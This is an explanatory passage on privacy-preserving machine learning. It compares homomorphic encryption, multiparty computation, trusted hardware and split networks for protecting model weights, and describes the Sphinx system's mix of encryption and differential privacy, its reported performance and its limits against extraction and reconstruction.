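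Arithmetic on encrypted numbers is slow. In *Sphinx*, Tian, Zeng and colleagues report that multiplying two encrypted lists of 2,048 numbers took about 1.9 milliseconds, including the steps needed before the next multiplication. That is nearly a microsecond per number, long enough for an ordinary processor core to do more than a thousand unencrypted multiplications. Multiplying an encrypted list by an unencrypted one was almost four times faster.

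Secure multiparty computation divides the secret among several servers. Suppose a weight is 7 and all sums wrap around at 100. The owner gives one server 52 and another 55. Either number looks random alone, but they add up to 107, which wraps around to 7. To multiply the weight by 3, each server triples its own share, which gives 56 and 65 after wrapping around. These add up to 121, which wraps around to 21. If the input is also secret, the servers have to exchange messages for every multiplication, and this traffic becomes a large part of the overhead. The secret is safe only if the servers don't pool their shares.

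Trusted hardware is a processor with a sealed area that the machine's operator can't read. The chip can prove which program is running inside, and the model owner sends the decryption key only if that program is the approved one. The program then works on decrypted data, which avoids most of the extra computation that encrypted data requires. The owner has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a flaw in the chip. Google's new system for training keyboard models carries this risk.

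The last method is to split the network. The user's device runs the first few layers and sends the intermediate values to the owner's server, which runs the rest. The user never sees the server's layers but has the first ones in full. The server doesn't receive the input, but the owner can often reconstruct it from the intermediate values. For example, if the device only doubled every pixel value, the owner could recover the image by halving them. Adding noise to the intermediate values can protect the input but reduces accuracy, and it doesn't hide any more of the model. When the owner and user train the network together, gradients also cross the split and may leak information.

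| Method | Who doesn't see the weights | What the owner has to rely on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | The cloud server | The encryption | Very slow arithmetic |
| Multiparty computation | Each server on its own | Servers that don't collude | Traffic between servers |
| Trusted hardware | The machine's operator | The chip and its maker | Flaws in the hardware |
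| Split network | The user, for the server's layers only | Keeping the important layers on the server | The user has the first layers |

Tian and colleagues compared the speed of earlier systems in 2022. They took rough figures from the original papers, which the table shows relative to multiparty computation with three servers:

| System | Time per answer | Training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | 100 | 1/100 |
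| Multiparty computation, two servers | 10 | 1/10 |
| Multiparty computation, three servers | 1 | 1 |
| Multiparty computation, four servers | 1/10 | 10 |
| DP-SGD without encryption | 1/100 | 100 |

On these figures, homomorphic encryption made both training and answering about 10,000 times slower than without encryption. Newer hardware and software may have narrowed the gap. The systems with more servers were faster partly because they relied on stronger assumptions, for example that most of the servers are honest.

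All four methods still give the user answers, and a model thief can learn from them. The three queries that copied the logistic regression model would work just as well if the model ran on encrypted weights, because the user would see the same probabilities.

Encrypting queries can make extraction harder to stop. If the owner can't read the queries, they can't check whether the queries repeat or lie near the decision boundary, and can't easily choose which answers to alter. They can still count the queries from each account. Encryption also doesn't limit what the answers reveal about the training data, so an owner who wants to protect both the model and the patients needs DP as well.

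### Encrypting one part and adding noise to the other

Sphinx combines homomorphic encryption with DP. Tian and colleagues designed it for a client who has private data and rents a server to train a network and run it. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a list of constants b, the biases. Sphinx encrypts b and leaves W readable, but the server only ever receives noisy updates to W. Each training step works like this:

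1. The client picks a random batch of examples, encrypts them and sends them to the server.
2. The server computes the gradients in encrypted form. It updates the encrypted biases itself and returns the gradients for W.
3. The client decrypts those gradients, clips them, averages them and adds Gaussian noise, as in DP-SGD.
4. The server receives the noisy average and updates W.

Because W isn't encrypted, the server mostly multiplies encrypted numbers by ordinary ones, which takes less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers. The client handles the steps that homomorphic encryption can't do directly, such as picking the largest of several values.

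When the client wants an answer from the finished network, random masks replace most of the encryption. Suppose a layer has W = 3 and b = 2, and the client's input is 5. Beforehand, the client picks the random number 4 and the server picks 10. They use encryption so that the client learns 3 × 4 + 2 − 10 = 4 and the server learns nothing. Later, the client sends 5 − 4 = 1, and the server replies with 3 × 1 + 10 = 13. The client adds 4 to this to get the correct output, 3 × 5 + 2 = 17.

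Tian and colleagues report that Sphinx trains 35 times faster than homomorphic encryption alone and classifies images about 10,000 times faster, taking 0.05 seconds for an MNIST digit and 0.08 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture. On MNIST it reached 96% accuracy at an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. That result is similar to DP-SGD's, but in Sphinx the client adds the noise, so the server doesn't need access to the original images.

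They also report better resistance to reconstruction attacks than DP alone at a similar privacy budget, because the server doesn't have the bias gradients. But in the earlier example of an attack on a single neuron, the weight gradient (0.1, 0.18, 0) is proportional to the input (0.5, 0.9, 0). Even without the bias gradient, the server could recover everything about the picture except its brightness, so in this simple case the noise has to provide most of the protection.

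Sphinx hides little of the model from the server. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs has 100,000 weights in W, which the server can read, and only 100 biases, which it can't. The server can therefore read 99.9% of the layer's parameters. A dishonest server with some labelled images of its own could probably fit new biases and have a working network.

It hides even less from the client, who sees the output of every layer and could solve for the weights one layer at a time. That is acceptable when the client owns the model. A company that wants to sell answers without revealing its model would need a different design.

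### When the owner wants to share the model

Many owners don't need to keep their model secret. A group of hospitals that trains a network together usually wants every member to have it, and a public health agency may want outside researchers to check its model for errors. DP training makes sharing the model much safer for the patients. Without it, the owner would have to worry that a future attack might extract patient data from a model that nobody can recall.

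Publishing a model can also protect the people who use it. If the model runs on their own devices, they don't have to send their photographs or messages to a company, but the company gives up control of the weights. Owners can avoid this trade-off with encryption or trusted hardware if they can accept the overhead or the risks.

Some models are dangerous to publish even when their training data is well protected. Yan and colleagues point out that attackers can use a model's weights to evade it, for instance when it filters spam or detects malware. A spam filter trained with a small epsilon reveals very little about any one message in its training data, but if the owner publishes it, spammers can test new messages against it on their own computers until one gets through.
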